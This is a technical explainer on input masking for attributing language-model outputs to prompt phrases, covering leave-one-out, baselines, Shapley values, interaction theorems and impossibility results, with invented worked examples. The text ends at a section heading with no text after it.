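# Masking input tokens to find which phrases a language model relies on

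## How masking a phrase measures a model's reliance on it

Researchers use input masking to find which parts of a prompt a language model relies on. They replace some words with a placeholder, run the model again, and compare the new output with the original. A sharp fall in the probability of the original answer suggests that the model was relying on the masked words. If the probability stays the same, either the model didn't use those words or another part of the prompt had the same effect.

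Masking is one kind of feature attribution, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) define in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input feature. Other kinds use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes. The simplest form of masking needs only the model's input and output probabilities.

### Grey squares and erased words

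Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used an early version of this method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether an image classifier was identifying the object in a photograph or only the scenery around it. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and with the face covered and a ball still in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". For a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, yet the label depended most on the wheel. Strong activity inside a network is therefore a poor guide to what its output depends on, while covering part of the input measures the effect on the output directly.

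Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did the same to text. They scored a word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased the word, averaged over the test sentences that contain it. In their tables, a positive score means that erasure hurt the prediction, though their printed formula has the opposite sign. On film reviews, "masterpiece" scored 104 in their most accurate network and 3.3 in their simplest. Some words had negative scores. Erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved the prediction, because a word that is usually an insult is part of a compliment there. They also trained a second system to search for the smallest set of words whose removal flips the label. Their networks used an older, recurrent design, and the best was only 52.6% accurate on fine-grained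 sentiment, so the word rankings are of historical interest, but current work on language models still uses the same operation.

### Tokens, embeddings and next-token probabilities

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A language model stores a vector of d numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. It receives the prompt as a sequence of these embeddings, with information about their positions. It uses the sequence to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

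Single tokens are often poor units for masking. The tutorial for Captum, a software library of attribution methods, uses the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The tokenizer can split "Palm" into "Pal" and "m", and an attribution for "m" would be useless. Even "Palm" is only part of the city's name. Researchers therefore group tokens into input phrases and keep or mask each phrase as a unit. The letter n stands for the number of phrases.

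### Building one masked sample

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The film was not good. Is this review positive or negative? Answer:" and outputs "negative". For simplicity, assume that every word is one token.

1. Group tokens into phrases. Let the phrases be [The film], [not] and [good], so that n = 3. The first has two tokens.
2. Set aside the background. The word "was", the question and the punctuation keep their own embeddings in every run.
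3. Choose which phrases to keep. Keeping [The film] and [good] while masking [not] is one masked state. Three phrases allow 2³ = 8 such states, and n phrases allow 2ⁿ.
4. Replace the embedding of every token in a masked phrase with a baseline value, a vector b that stands for absence. Every other embedding stays as it was.

The result is the masked sample x_S, where S is the set of kept phrases. Here the model receives "The film was ▢ good", followed by the unchanged question. Masking [The film] would replace two embeddings with two baseline vectors, so the prompt would stay the same length.

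*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), a study of language models that name the charge in criminal cases, uses this method. The researchers chose ten phrases by hand for each case and kept everything else constant, including the closing question about which crime the defendant committed. They made sure that removing all ten would substantially change the judgment. This precaution is sensible, but a phrase outside the ten still can't receive any attribution, however heavily the model relies on it.

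### The output score

Comparing runs requires a single number per run. The criminal-law study uses the log-odds of the target answer, summed over its tokens:

v(x_S) = Σₜ log( pₜ / (1 − pₜ) )

Here pₜ is the probability the model assigns to the answer's t-th token, given the masked prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The researcher supplies the answer and records these probabilities, instead of having the model generate a new answer.

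*ContextCite* (2024), a method that traces a generated answer back to sources in the prompt, uses log-odds instead of probability because it fits a linear model, which adds a fixed amount for each source present. These sums can fall below 0 or above 1, which probabilities can't, whereas log-odds can take any value. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses log-odds for the same reason when the units are tokens.

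The same rise in probability also changes the log-odds more near certainty. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.989 to 0.999 adds 2.4. This is useful when the probability of a confident model's answer hardly changes, but it also magnifies differences that no user would notice. For a single token, the log-odds equal its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all other tokens' logits, so the score measures the answer's lead over all other tokens combined.

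For answers of more than one token, the criminal-law study adds up the log-odds of the separate tokens, whereas *ContextCite* takes the log-odds of the whole response's probability. If an answer has two tokens with probability 0.9 each, the first method gives 4.39. The second gives 1.45, the log-odds of the joint probability 0.81. Both results are called log-odds, but they are equal only for one-token answers.

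### Leave-one-out

The simplest attribution is leave-one-out: the score with every phrase kept, minus the score with one phrase masked.

leave-one-out for phrase i = v(x_N) − v(x_{N∖{i}})

N is the set of all n phrases. A positive value means the phrase raised the answer's score, and a negative value means the phrase lowered it. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes the same procedure with plain probabilities. The numbers below are invented for the film review, with "negative" as the target answer.

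| Masked phrase | Review as the model receives it | Probability of "negative" | Output score | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | The film was not good | 0.95 | 2.94 | |
| The film | ▢ ▢ was not good | 0.94 | 2.75 | 0.19 |
| not | The film was ▢ good | 0.10 | −2.20 | 5.14 |
| good | The film was not ▢ | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| all three | ▢ ▢ was ▢ ▢ | 0.50 | 0.00 | |

The ranking looks reasonable, but the sizes are harder to interpret. The three values add up to 6.89, although the three phrases together raise the score by only 2.94. The sum is larger because the effects of "not" and "good" depend on each other. "Good" supports the answer "negative" when "not" is present and counts against it when "not" is absent. Leave-one-out measures each phrase's effect only when all the others are present, so it is an attribution only in the loose sense that it gives each phrase a number,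 and it doesn't divide the total exactly. Shapley values, which average a phrase's effect over all orders in which the phrases could be added, do sum to the total.

The opposite error is worse in practice because it hides reliance altogether. Captum's tutorial describes a hypothetical model that gives "playing golf" a high probability if the person is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. When the prompt includes both facts, masking either one alone leaves the other to support the answer, so both phrases score about zero, even though masking them together would lower the probability. A leave-one-out value near zero is therefore weak evidence that a phrase is irrelevant, particularly when the prompt repeats information.

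Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 model runs for n phrases. That is still a lot of computation when the phrases are the many passages of a long context, and *AttriBoT* (2024) collects ways to approximate leave-one-out with less.

### What stands in for a missing phrase

So far b has been an unspecified vector. Researchers have represented a phrase's absence in quite different ways, some by changing the text itself and others by changing only its embeddings.

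| Stand-in | Effect on length and word position |
|---|---|
| Nothing (delete the text) | Shortens the prompt; every later word moves forward |
| Mask token or padding token | None, with one stand-in per masked token |
| Zero vector | None; only the embedding changes |
| Mean embedding over many tokens | None; only the embedding changes |
| Learned vector | None; only the embedding changes |
| Text sampled from another model | None if the new text has as many tokens as the old; otherwise later words shift |

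Deleting a phrase also shifts the words after it, so a fall in the score could come from either change. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes a method that avoids this shift and leaves the embeddings unchanged. It sets the attention weights from other tokens to the masked ones to zero and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, so the kept tokens hold their positions. Mask tokens suit only models trained with them, such as BERT, which was trained to fill in blanks.

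An attribution also depends on what replaces the phrase. By default, Captum removes the text, so removing "Dave" leaves the sample prompt without a subject. The tutorial then tries realistic substitutes, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". Compared with "Seattle", "Palm Coast" counts in favour of "playing golf" and against "hiking", but a different city could reverse both results. Captum can also average over several substitutes, which makes the comparison less arbitrary, though the result still depends on which substitutes are chosen. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement over Shapley-based attributions to the question of what it means for an input to be absent.

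### Stating what an attribution explains

The stand-in is one of several choices behind any attribution. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists five others: the score, the output being explained, how the model generates text, which features can receive attribution, and what stays fixed. Nguyen argues that attribution numbers have no definite meaning unless these choices are specified. In the film example, the score is the log-odds, the output is the answer "negative", the model generates text token by token, and the three phrases can receive attribution. Everything else in the prompt is fixed, meaning that it stays unchanged in the model's input and is never masked.

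This care is necessary because each token a language model generates becomes an input for the next. Nguyen gives the example of the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" with the output "Le chien est noir." If all the text before "noir" is eligible for attribution, most of the attribution falls on "Le chien est", which does help to predict the next word. If those three words stay fixed and only the prompt is eligible, the attribution concentrates on "black". Both results are correct, but the first measures reliance on all the preceding text and the second measures reliance on the prompt alone.

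Nguyen calls mistaking the former for the latter the self-attribution fallacy. It can lead a practitioner to fix the wrong thing. For example, someone checking a summary for an invented fact might find most of the attribution on the summary's own earlier words and conclude that the source document played no part, even though the calculation never isolated the source document's role.

Nguyen measured the effect on 120 short questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, an openly available language model. On average, 29% of the attribution went to the model's own generated tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt and 36% to formatting tokens. Fixing the generated text also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rankings with and without fixed text had a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the same order, and shared little more than half of their top five tokens. The choice of score had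 a similarly large effect, as rankings by logit, log-probability and probability had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with one another.

All these figures come from answers of at most 16 tokens and from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input. They do not carry over directly to masking. Leave-one-out avoids part of the last problem. Probability, log-probability and log-odds always rise and fall together, so for a one-token answer, switching among them changes the sizes of the leave-one-out values but not their order. Switching to the raw logit can change the order, because the raw logit ignores the competing tokens. Switching scores can also change the order for an attribution that averages over many masked states. The point about eligible features applies fully to masking, because someone has to decide whether the model's own earlier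 words are among the phrases to mask.

After masking a phrase, one can either re-score the original answer or let the model write a new one. Nguyen treats these as separate questions. The output score defined above applies to re-scoring.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose an attribution highlights "not" and "good" in the film review. Most readers would find that convincing, since a person would point to the same words. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation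 shows how the model reached its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human approval cannot test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. People who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which predictions to trust, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached them.

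The criminal-law study has an example of the reverse. In one prompt, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, and Bob hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. According to the researchers' analysis, a model's score for Andy's charge, assault, depended partly on "with a shovel" and "death", phrases that describe what Bob did. A lawyer would reject those as grounds for charging Andy. If the analysis is faithful, the model is at fault, and changing the explanation to satisfy the lawyer would hide that fault.

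One common test of an explanation's faithfulness is to erase the phrases it ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. They also point out that explanations that give each part of the input its own score assume the parts contribute independently, an assumption they don't endorse. It fails for "The film was not good", where the word "not" changes the sign of the effect of "good".

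## What can be proved from all 2^n masked states

A prompt with n phrases has 2ⁿ masked states because each phrase can be either kept or masked. Leave-one-out uses only n + 1 of them. Running the model on all 2ⁿ states gives a complete table of output scores, and several theorems apply to that table.

The computing time also doubles with each added phrase. If one model run takes half a second, the 1,024 states of ten phrases take about 9 minutes, the 1,048,576 states of twenty phrases about 6 days, and the states of thirty phrases about 17 years. Researchers who want every state therefore tend to work with about ten phrases, as in *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, the criminal-law study. For longer lists, they have to sample the states and estimate the rest.

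### A worked example with three phrases

Suppose a model judges a film review, with "negative" as the target answer, and a researcher masks "not", "good" and "film" in every combination. The scores below are invented and separate from the invented probabilities in the earlier film example.

| Phrases kept | Output score | Interaction of exactly these phrases |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | |
| not | 0.5 | 0.5 |
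| good | −2 | −2 |
| film | 0 | 0 |
| not, good | 1.5 | 3 |
| not, film | 0.5 | 0 |
| good, film | −2 | 0 |
| not, good, film | 1.5 | 0 |

Leave-one-out compares the last row with the three rows above it. Masking "not" lowers the score from 1.5 to −2, so "not" gets 3.5. Masking "good" lowers it to 0.5, so "good" gets 1.0, and "film" gets 0. By this measure "good" supports "negative", but when "good" is the only phrase left, the score is −2, the lowest value in the table.

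Interactions separate the two effects. For a set S of phrases, the interaction is

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(x_T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of phrases in S. A score enters with a plus sign if T leaves out an even number of the phrases in S, and with a minus sign if it leaves out an odd number. For a single phrase, this is the score with that phrase alone minus the score with nothing, which gives 0.5 for "not" and −2 for "good". For the pair it is

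I({not, good}) = v(not, good) − v(not) − v(good) + v(none) = 1.5 − 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 3

If the two words had independent effects, their combined score would be 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Their combined score is 1.5, so the interaction is 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3. Every interaction involving "film" is zero. An interaction is also called a Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, who used the same quantity in game theory to measure what a group of players earns together beyond what its smaller subgroups earn.

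### Shapley values

The Shapley value also comes from game theory. Imagine starting with every phrase masked and restoring the phrases one at a time, in some order. Each phrase changes the score when it arrives. A phrase's Shapley value is its average change over all n! possible orders, and a formula groups together the orders in which the same phrases come first:

φ(i) = Σ_{S⊆N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(x_{S∪{i}}) − v(x_S) ]

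The factor in the first brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the phrases in S arrive before phrase i.

Three phrases can be added in six orders. "Good" raises the score by 1.0 in the three orders where it comes after "not" and lowers it by 2 in the three where it comes before, so its average effect is −0.5. "Not" raises the score by 0.5 when it comes before "good" and by 3.5 when it comes after, which averages to 2.0.

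| Phrase | Change when added to a fully masked prompt | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| good | −2 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

"Good" thus supports the answer "negative" under leave-one-out and opposes it under the Shapley value. Interactions show why. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its phrases:

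φ(i) = Σ_{S∋i} I(S) / |S|

The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its phrases, because an interaction enters the score only when the last of its phrases is added, and in a random order each phrase is equally likely to be last. Leave-one-out gives the whole interaction to every phrase in it. "Good" has an effect of −2 on its own and an interaction of 3 with "not", so leave-one-out gives it −2 + 3 = 1, while the Shapley value gives it −2 + 1.5 = −0.5.

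The same rule explains the sums. The leave-one-out scores add up to 4.5 because they count the interaction of 3 twice, whereas the Shapley values add up to 1.5, the actual difference between the full prompt and the fully masked one. But the Shapley value of "good" is −0.5, and adding the word always changes the score by either −2 or +1. Leave-one-out is therefore the better choice for finding out what happens to this review without "good", since the Shapley value is a way of dividing the total.

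Researchers often prefer the Shapley value because it is the only attribution that satisfies five conditions listed by Zheng and colleagues. Anonymity means that renaming the phrases does not change their values. Symmetry means that two phrases with identical effects get equal values, and dummy means that a phrase that never changes the score gets zero. Additivity means that if the score is the sum of two other scores, the values add up in the same way. Efficiency means that the values sum to the total change in score.

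Dropping the last condition allows other choices, such as the Banzhaf value, which averages a phrase's effect over all states of the other phrases instead of over orders. Zheng and colleagues prove that it assigns I(S) / 2^{|S|−1} to each phrase in S. Each phrase in a pair still gets half, so the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same in the film example. In a three-phrase interaction, each phrase gets a quarter, and the remaining quarter is not assigned to any phrase.

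### Interactions reproduce every score exactly

In the film example, adding up the interactions among the phrases that remain gives back the original score. With "not" and "good" kept, the sum is 0.5 − 2 + 3 = 1.5, as in the table. The universal matching theorem establishes that this always works. For every set T of kept phrases,

v(x_T) = v(x_∅) + Σ_{S⊆T, S≠∅} I(S)

The proof needs only the definition of an interaction and a fact about binomial coefficients.

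1. Apply the definition to the empty set as well, so that I(∅) = v(x_∅). The right-hand side becomes the sum of I(S) over all subsets S of T.
2. Replace each I(S) by its definition. This gives a double sum, over every S inside T and every L inside S, of (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(x_L).
3. Collect the terms that contain the same score v(x_L). Its coefficient is the sum of (−1)^{|S|−|L|} over every S that contains L and lies inside T.
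4. If L = T, the only possible S is T itself, and the coefficient is 1.
5. If L is smaller than T, let k be the number of phrases in T but not in L. There are C(k, m) ways to form S by adding m of those k phrases to L, where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from k. The coefficient is Σ C(k, m)(−1)^m = (1 − 1)^k = 0.

Only v(x_T) survives, which proves the theorem.

These steps work for any table of scores, whether or not a language model produced them. If the scores were 1,024 random numbers, the interactions would match them just as exactly. There are as many interactions as scores, counting the empty set, so the interactions hold the same information as the table in another form. Changing the baseline, the stand-in for the masked words, would change the scores and the interactions, but they would still match exactly, even if a poor baseline had created some of the interactions.

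Exact matching is therefore no evidence about a model's internal workings. The criminal-law study nevertheless treats the theorem as a partial guarantee that each interaction is roughly a pattern "equivalently used by the LLM". *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from it that interactions are the detailed inference patterns that make up a model's internal logic. The same argument works equally well for dice, so it can't support either conclusion. Better evidence would be a result that could have turned out differently, such as finding that a handful of interactions is enough.

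### When a few interactions are enough

Random outputs on the masked states would produce hundreds of sizeable interactions, but trained networks seem to produce far fewer. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) counts an interaction as salient if its absolute value exceeds 5% of the largest for the same input. By that standard, it finds only about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in networks trained for a range of tasks. Researchers call this property sparsity. Unlike universal matching, sparsity is an empirical claim that could be false.

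Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, looked for conditions that guarantee sparsity. Their proof uses ū(m), the mean of v(x_S) − v(x_∅) over all states that keep exactly m phrases. The proof assumes the following.

1. No interaction involves more than M phrases, where M is smaller than n.
2. The average score never falls as more phrases remain, so ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
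3. Masking does not reduce the average score too sharply. For some positive constant p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m. With p = 1, half of the phrases must preserve at least half of the average score. With p = 2, they must preserve at least a quarter.

Much of the proof depends on the third condition. Setting m′ = 1 and m = n gives ū(n) ≤ n^p · ū(1), so the average score can grow at most as a power of n, while the number of possible interactions grows exponentially. Ren and colleagues use this to derive a limit on the sum of the interactions of each order, where an interaction's order is the number of phrases in it. If the terms in that sum don't cancel, only a limited number of them can be large.

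For interactions of order k with strength at least τ, the resulting bound is of order n^{p+δ} / (τ|η|), where δ is a correction to the exponent and η is the sum of all interactions of that order divided by the sum of their absolute values. If positive and negative interactions nearly cancel, η is close to zero and the bound is very loose.

Later work often shortens the bound to O(n^p), so the number of salient interactions grows no faster than a constant times n^p. The criminal-law study reports that p is usually between 1.5 and 2.0, while Ren and colleagues measured about 0.9 to 1.5. For ten phrases, n^p is about 32 with p = 1.5 and 100 with p = 2.0. The short form leaves out τ and η, which can matter more than p when n is this small. Cancellation is also common in practice. Using a related measure that pools all orders, the criminal-law study found that more than 60% of the interaction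 effects cancelled in 14 of its 15 model-dataset combinations.

Ren and colleagues tested the theory on three language models that are now several generations old. They masked ten words in each of 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, which gives 1,024 possible interactions per sentence.

| Model | Sentences that meet condition 2 | Salient interactions, condition 2 met | Salient interactions, condition 2 not met | Average upper bound |
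|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

The interactions were sparse, and the averages stayed well under the bound, although individual sentences varied a lot. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52 around a mean of 29. The test provides less evidence about the theorem itself. Ren and colleagues set M to 9, so with ten words the first condition rules out only the interaction that contains all ten. They also used ten words throughout, so the results don't show how the count grows with n, which is the subject of the bound.

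If a condition fails, universal matching still holds, but the theorem no longer limits the number of salient interactions. That number may still be small, as it was for the sentences that broke the second condition. The film example also breaks that condition, because its average score falls from 0 with no phrases to −0.5 with one, before rising to 0 with two and 1.5 with three. It still has only three non-zero interactions.

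In other cases the list really does become long, and Ren and colleagues describe several:

- Random noise in the score accumulates, because an interaction among |S| phrases adds up 2^{|S|} noisy scores. For ten phrases the variance is 1,024 times that of a single score, so the typical error is 32 times as large.
- A score that depends on whether the number of kept phrases is odd or even gives every set of phrases a non-zero interaction. Tasks that depend on every input at once, such as checking whether a string of digits has an odd number of 1s, can have the same effect.
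- A score that rises and falls periodically, like a sine wave, also spreads over many interactions.
- A score that needs only one of many phrases produces a large number of interactions, even though the rule behind it is simple.

More recent models still look sparse by this kind of measure. Qin and colleagues masked the words of multiple-choice questions and tried to reproduce the model's scores on all the masked inputs using only the strongest interactions. The top 3% or 5% came close to matching every score. This is a much better test than matching the scores exactly with all the interactions, because it could have failed. One of their questions has 13 words to mask, which gives 16,384 interactions by their method. Keeping 3% leaves about 490, which greatly reduces the computation but is still a long list for a person to read.

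Weak interactions can also matter as a group. In one assault case from the criminal-law study, the 50 strongest interactions had an average strength of 0.078, and the other 1,998 averaged 0.005, so the strong ones total 3.9 and the weak ones about 10. Leaving out the weak ones is safe only if their positive and negative effects largely cancel on the masked states that matter.

According to *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, no theory ensures that a salient interaction represents a meaningful concept that carries over to other inputs, even when the interactions are sparse. Researchers have to check that separately, for instance by looking for the same interactions in other examples of the same category.

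### AND and OR interactions

The interactions so far are AND interactions, which contribute to the score only if all of their phrases are present. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the idiom "raining cats and dogs", which loses the meaning of heavy rain if any of its four words is masked.

Some rules need only one of several phrases. In the review "This movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to signal a negative opinion. Suppose the score is 2 when at least one of them is present and 0 when both are masked. AND interactions describe this with an effect of 2 for "boring", 2 for "disappointing", and −2 for the pair to correct the double counting. A single OR interaction of 2 describes the same scores, because it contributes whenever any of its phrases is present. An OR rule over ten phrases takes one OR interaction but 1,023 AND interactions.

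To use both kinds, researchers split each score into two parts, v(x_T) = v_and(x_T) + v_or(x_T). The AND interactions come from v_and by the earlier formula. The OR interactions come from v_or with the roles of kept and masked phrases reversed:

I_or(S) = −Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v_or(x_{N∖T})

An OR interaction is in effect an AND interaction with the roles of "present" and "masked" swapped, because at least one phrase is present unless all of them are masked.

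The model does not determine how its scores are split into AND and OR parts. The criminal-law study sets v_and(x_T) = 0.5 v(x_T) + γ_T and v_or(x_T) = 0.5 v(x_T) − γ_T, with one adjustable number γ_T for every masked state. It then chooses those numbers to minimise the summed absolute values of all the interactions, which pushes many of them towards zero. Every choice of γ_T matches the model's scores exactly, so the preference for a short list of interactions decides which explanation the researcher sees. For n phrases there are 2ⁿ scores but 2^{n+1} interactions, so ten phrases give 2,048 interactions for 1,024 scores.

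The preference may not settle the matter either. Here are two AND-OR explanations of the invented film scores:

| Interaction | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| "not" alone | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| "good" alone | −2 | 0 |
| "not" AND "good" | 3 | 1 |
| "not" OR "good" | 0 | −2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Explanations A and B both reproduce all eight scores with three non-zero interactions. The absolute values of the interactions have the same sum in both, and it is the lowest possible for these scores. But in explanation A, "good" has a strong effect of its own, while in explanation B it acts only together with "not" or as an alternative to it. The fitting procedure does not favour either explanation, so if a researcher calls these interactions the model's reasoning patterns, the patterns they report depend on where the optimiser stops.

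Shapley values avoid this problem because they depend only on the scores, whereas a list of AND and OR interactions also depends on the split. Zheng and colleagues prove that dividing each AND and OR interaction equally among its phrases always gives the Shapley values. In explanation B, "good" receives half of 1 and half of −2, which add up to −0.5, the same as before.

The split also makes the sparsity theorem harder to rely on. Ren and colleagues prove their bound for AND interactions computed from the model's score. In an AND-OR explanation, the theorem's conditions have to hold for the two fitted parts instead. A short list of interactions is also weaker evidence when the procedure has twice as many to choose from and searches specifically for a short list.

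### Merging tokens changes the attribution

Grouping tokens into phrases reduces computation. For example, merging twenty tokens into ten phrases cuts the number of masked states by a factor of 1,024. Grouping can also change the Shapley values, even when the model and the prompt stay the same.

Suppose three units have only one interaction, which has strength 1 and involves all three. Each unit's Shapley value is a third. If two of the units are merged into a phrase, the interaction is between the phrase and the remaining unit, so each gets a half. The phrase's value is less than the two thirds its parts had in total, and the remaining unit's value rises from a third to a half only because the other two were merged.

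Tokenizers can create the same discrepancy. Zheng and colleagues consider a tokenizer that splits "raining" into "rain" and "-ing". If the idiom "raining cats and dogs" has a single interaction among all its tokens, the two pieces of "raining" together get two fifths of it, whereas the whole word gets a quarter if it counts as one unit. Two models with different tokenizers could therefore appear to rely on "raining" to different degrees even if their scores were identical.

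The size of the discrepancy depends on how many participants each interaction has before and after merging. Suppose an interaction involves k tokens inside the phrase and r units outside it. Before merging, the k tokens together get k/(k + r) of the interaction. After merging, the phrase counts as one unit and gets 1/(r + 1). These shares differ only when two or more of the phrase's tokens interact with something outside it.

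Zheng and colleagues propose a separate score for a group of tokens. It includes only the interactions that contain the whole group, and it gives the group a share of each in proportion to its size:

φ(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} (|S| / |T|) · [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ]

For the interaction among three units, this gives the pair two thirds, so its score equals the sum of its parts. The two differ when tokens in the group also act without one another. In the film example, with AND interactions only, "not good" gets 3, even though adding the phrase to the prompt changes the score by only 1.5. The formula counts what the two words do jointly but leaves out their separate effects, 0.5 for "not" and −2 for "good", because neither involves the whole phrase.

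The same reasoning can help a researcher decide which tokens to merge. If most of the interactions that involve any token in a group contain the whole group, the model handles the group roughly as a unit. Zheng and colleagues score this from 0 to 1. They first trained small networks to imitate 20 functions with known interactions. Groups that belonged together averaged 0.948, and groups that the function never used as a whole averaged 0.013. In BERT-large, an older language model, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which splits the film name "Blair Witch", scored 0.425. The tests on known functions are convincing, but two phrases from film reviews are too few to show much about language models in general.

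### An impossibility theorem

Reducing all 2ⁿ scores to one number per phrase loses information. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* how serious this loss can be for attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its values sum to the difference between the output for the real input and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

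A positive attribution doesn't show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose two models each take one feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A outputs the input unchanged. Model B's output rises to 1.5 at an input of 0.5 and then falls, passing through 1 at an input of 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so every complete attribution gives the feature a value of 1 in both. Yet increasing the input slightly above 1 raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

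The theorem extends this to models with many features. It concerns a user who looks only at the attribution and tries to tell two kinds of behaviour near the input apart, such as rising and falling. The user's test has a sensitivity, the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and a specificity, the chance of reporting nothing when it is absent. Measured on the least favourable models, the two satisfy

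specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both and reaches this limit, so no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee anything better.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline places some weight outside the small range the user is asking about. They also assume that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with suitable straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these assumptions, they prove that for any local behaviour and any chosen number, some model has exactly that behaviour and receives exactly that number as its attribution. Two models with opposite behaviours can therefore have the same attribution, so no test based on that attribution can tell them apart.

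This is a worst-case result, and a trained model might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested attribution methods on neural networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. The methods had to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes to the feature would have much effect. SHAP, a widely used Shapley-based method, and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. None of the experiments used a language model.

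Switching to another method with the same mathematical properties is unlikely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual conditions, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. That proof relies on there being several models that perform about equally well but use different features, so it is less relevant to an attribution for one fixed language model.

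Despite Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, the attributions are reliable for linear models, and gradients correctly answer questions about sufficiently small changes. Extra knowledge about the training method or the data could also rule out the troublesome models, though the theorem doesn't identify what knowledge would be enough. The theorem doesn't apply to leave-one-out, which is not complete, but leave-one-out can't distinguish models A and B either, since it also gives the feature a value of 1 in both.

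The theorem concerns features with many possible values, but a phrase that is only ever kept or masked has two. The full table has the answer to any question about keeping or masking phrases, such as whether "good" still has an effect once "not" is masked. It contains no information about the effect of replacing "good" with "decent", so neither does a Shapley value calculated from it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the exact question first, then running the model on inputs that answer it. They prove that this works for testing whether a model responds to a feature, provided that the model's output can't change faster than a known rate. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 model runs give no false alarms and detect a real effect more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially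 with the number of features, much as it does for masked states.

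## Choosing and learning the baseline that stands for absence

Every score in the table of 2ⁿ masked states, except the score of the full prompt, depends on the baseline value b. Universal matching holds for every b, so it gives no reason to prefer one. This problem doesn't arise in game theory, where a player can be absent without being replaced. To remove a phrase from a language model's prompt, we have to either put something in its place or shorten the prompt.

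### Two ways a baseline can fail

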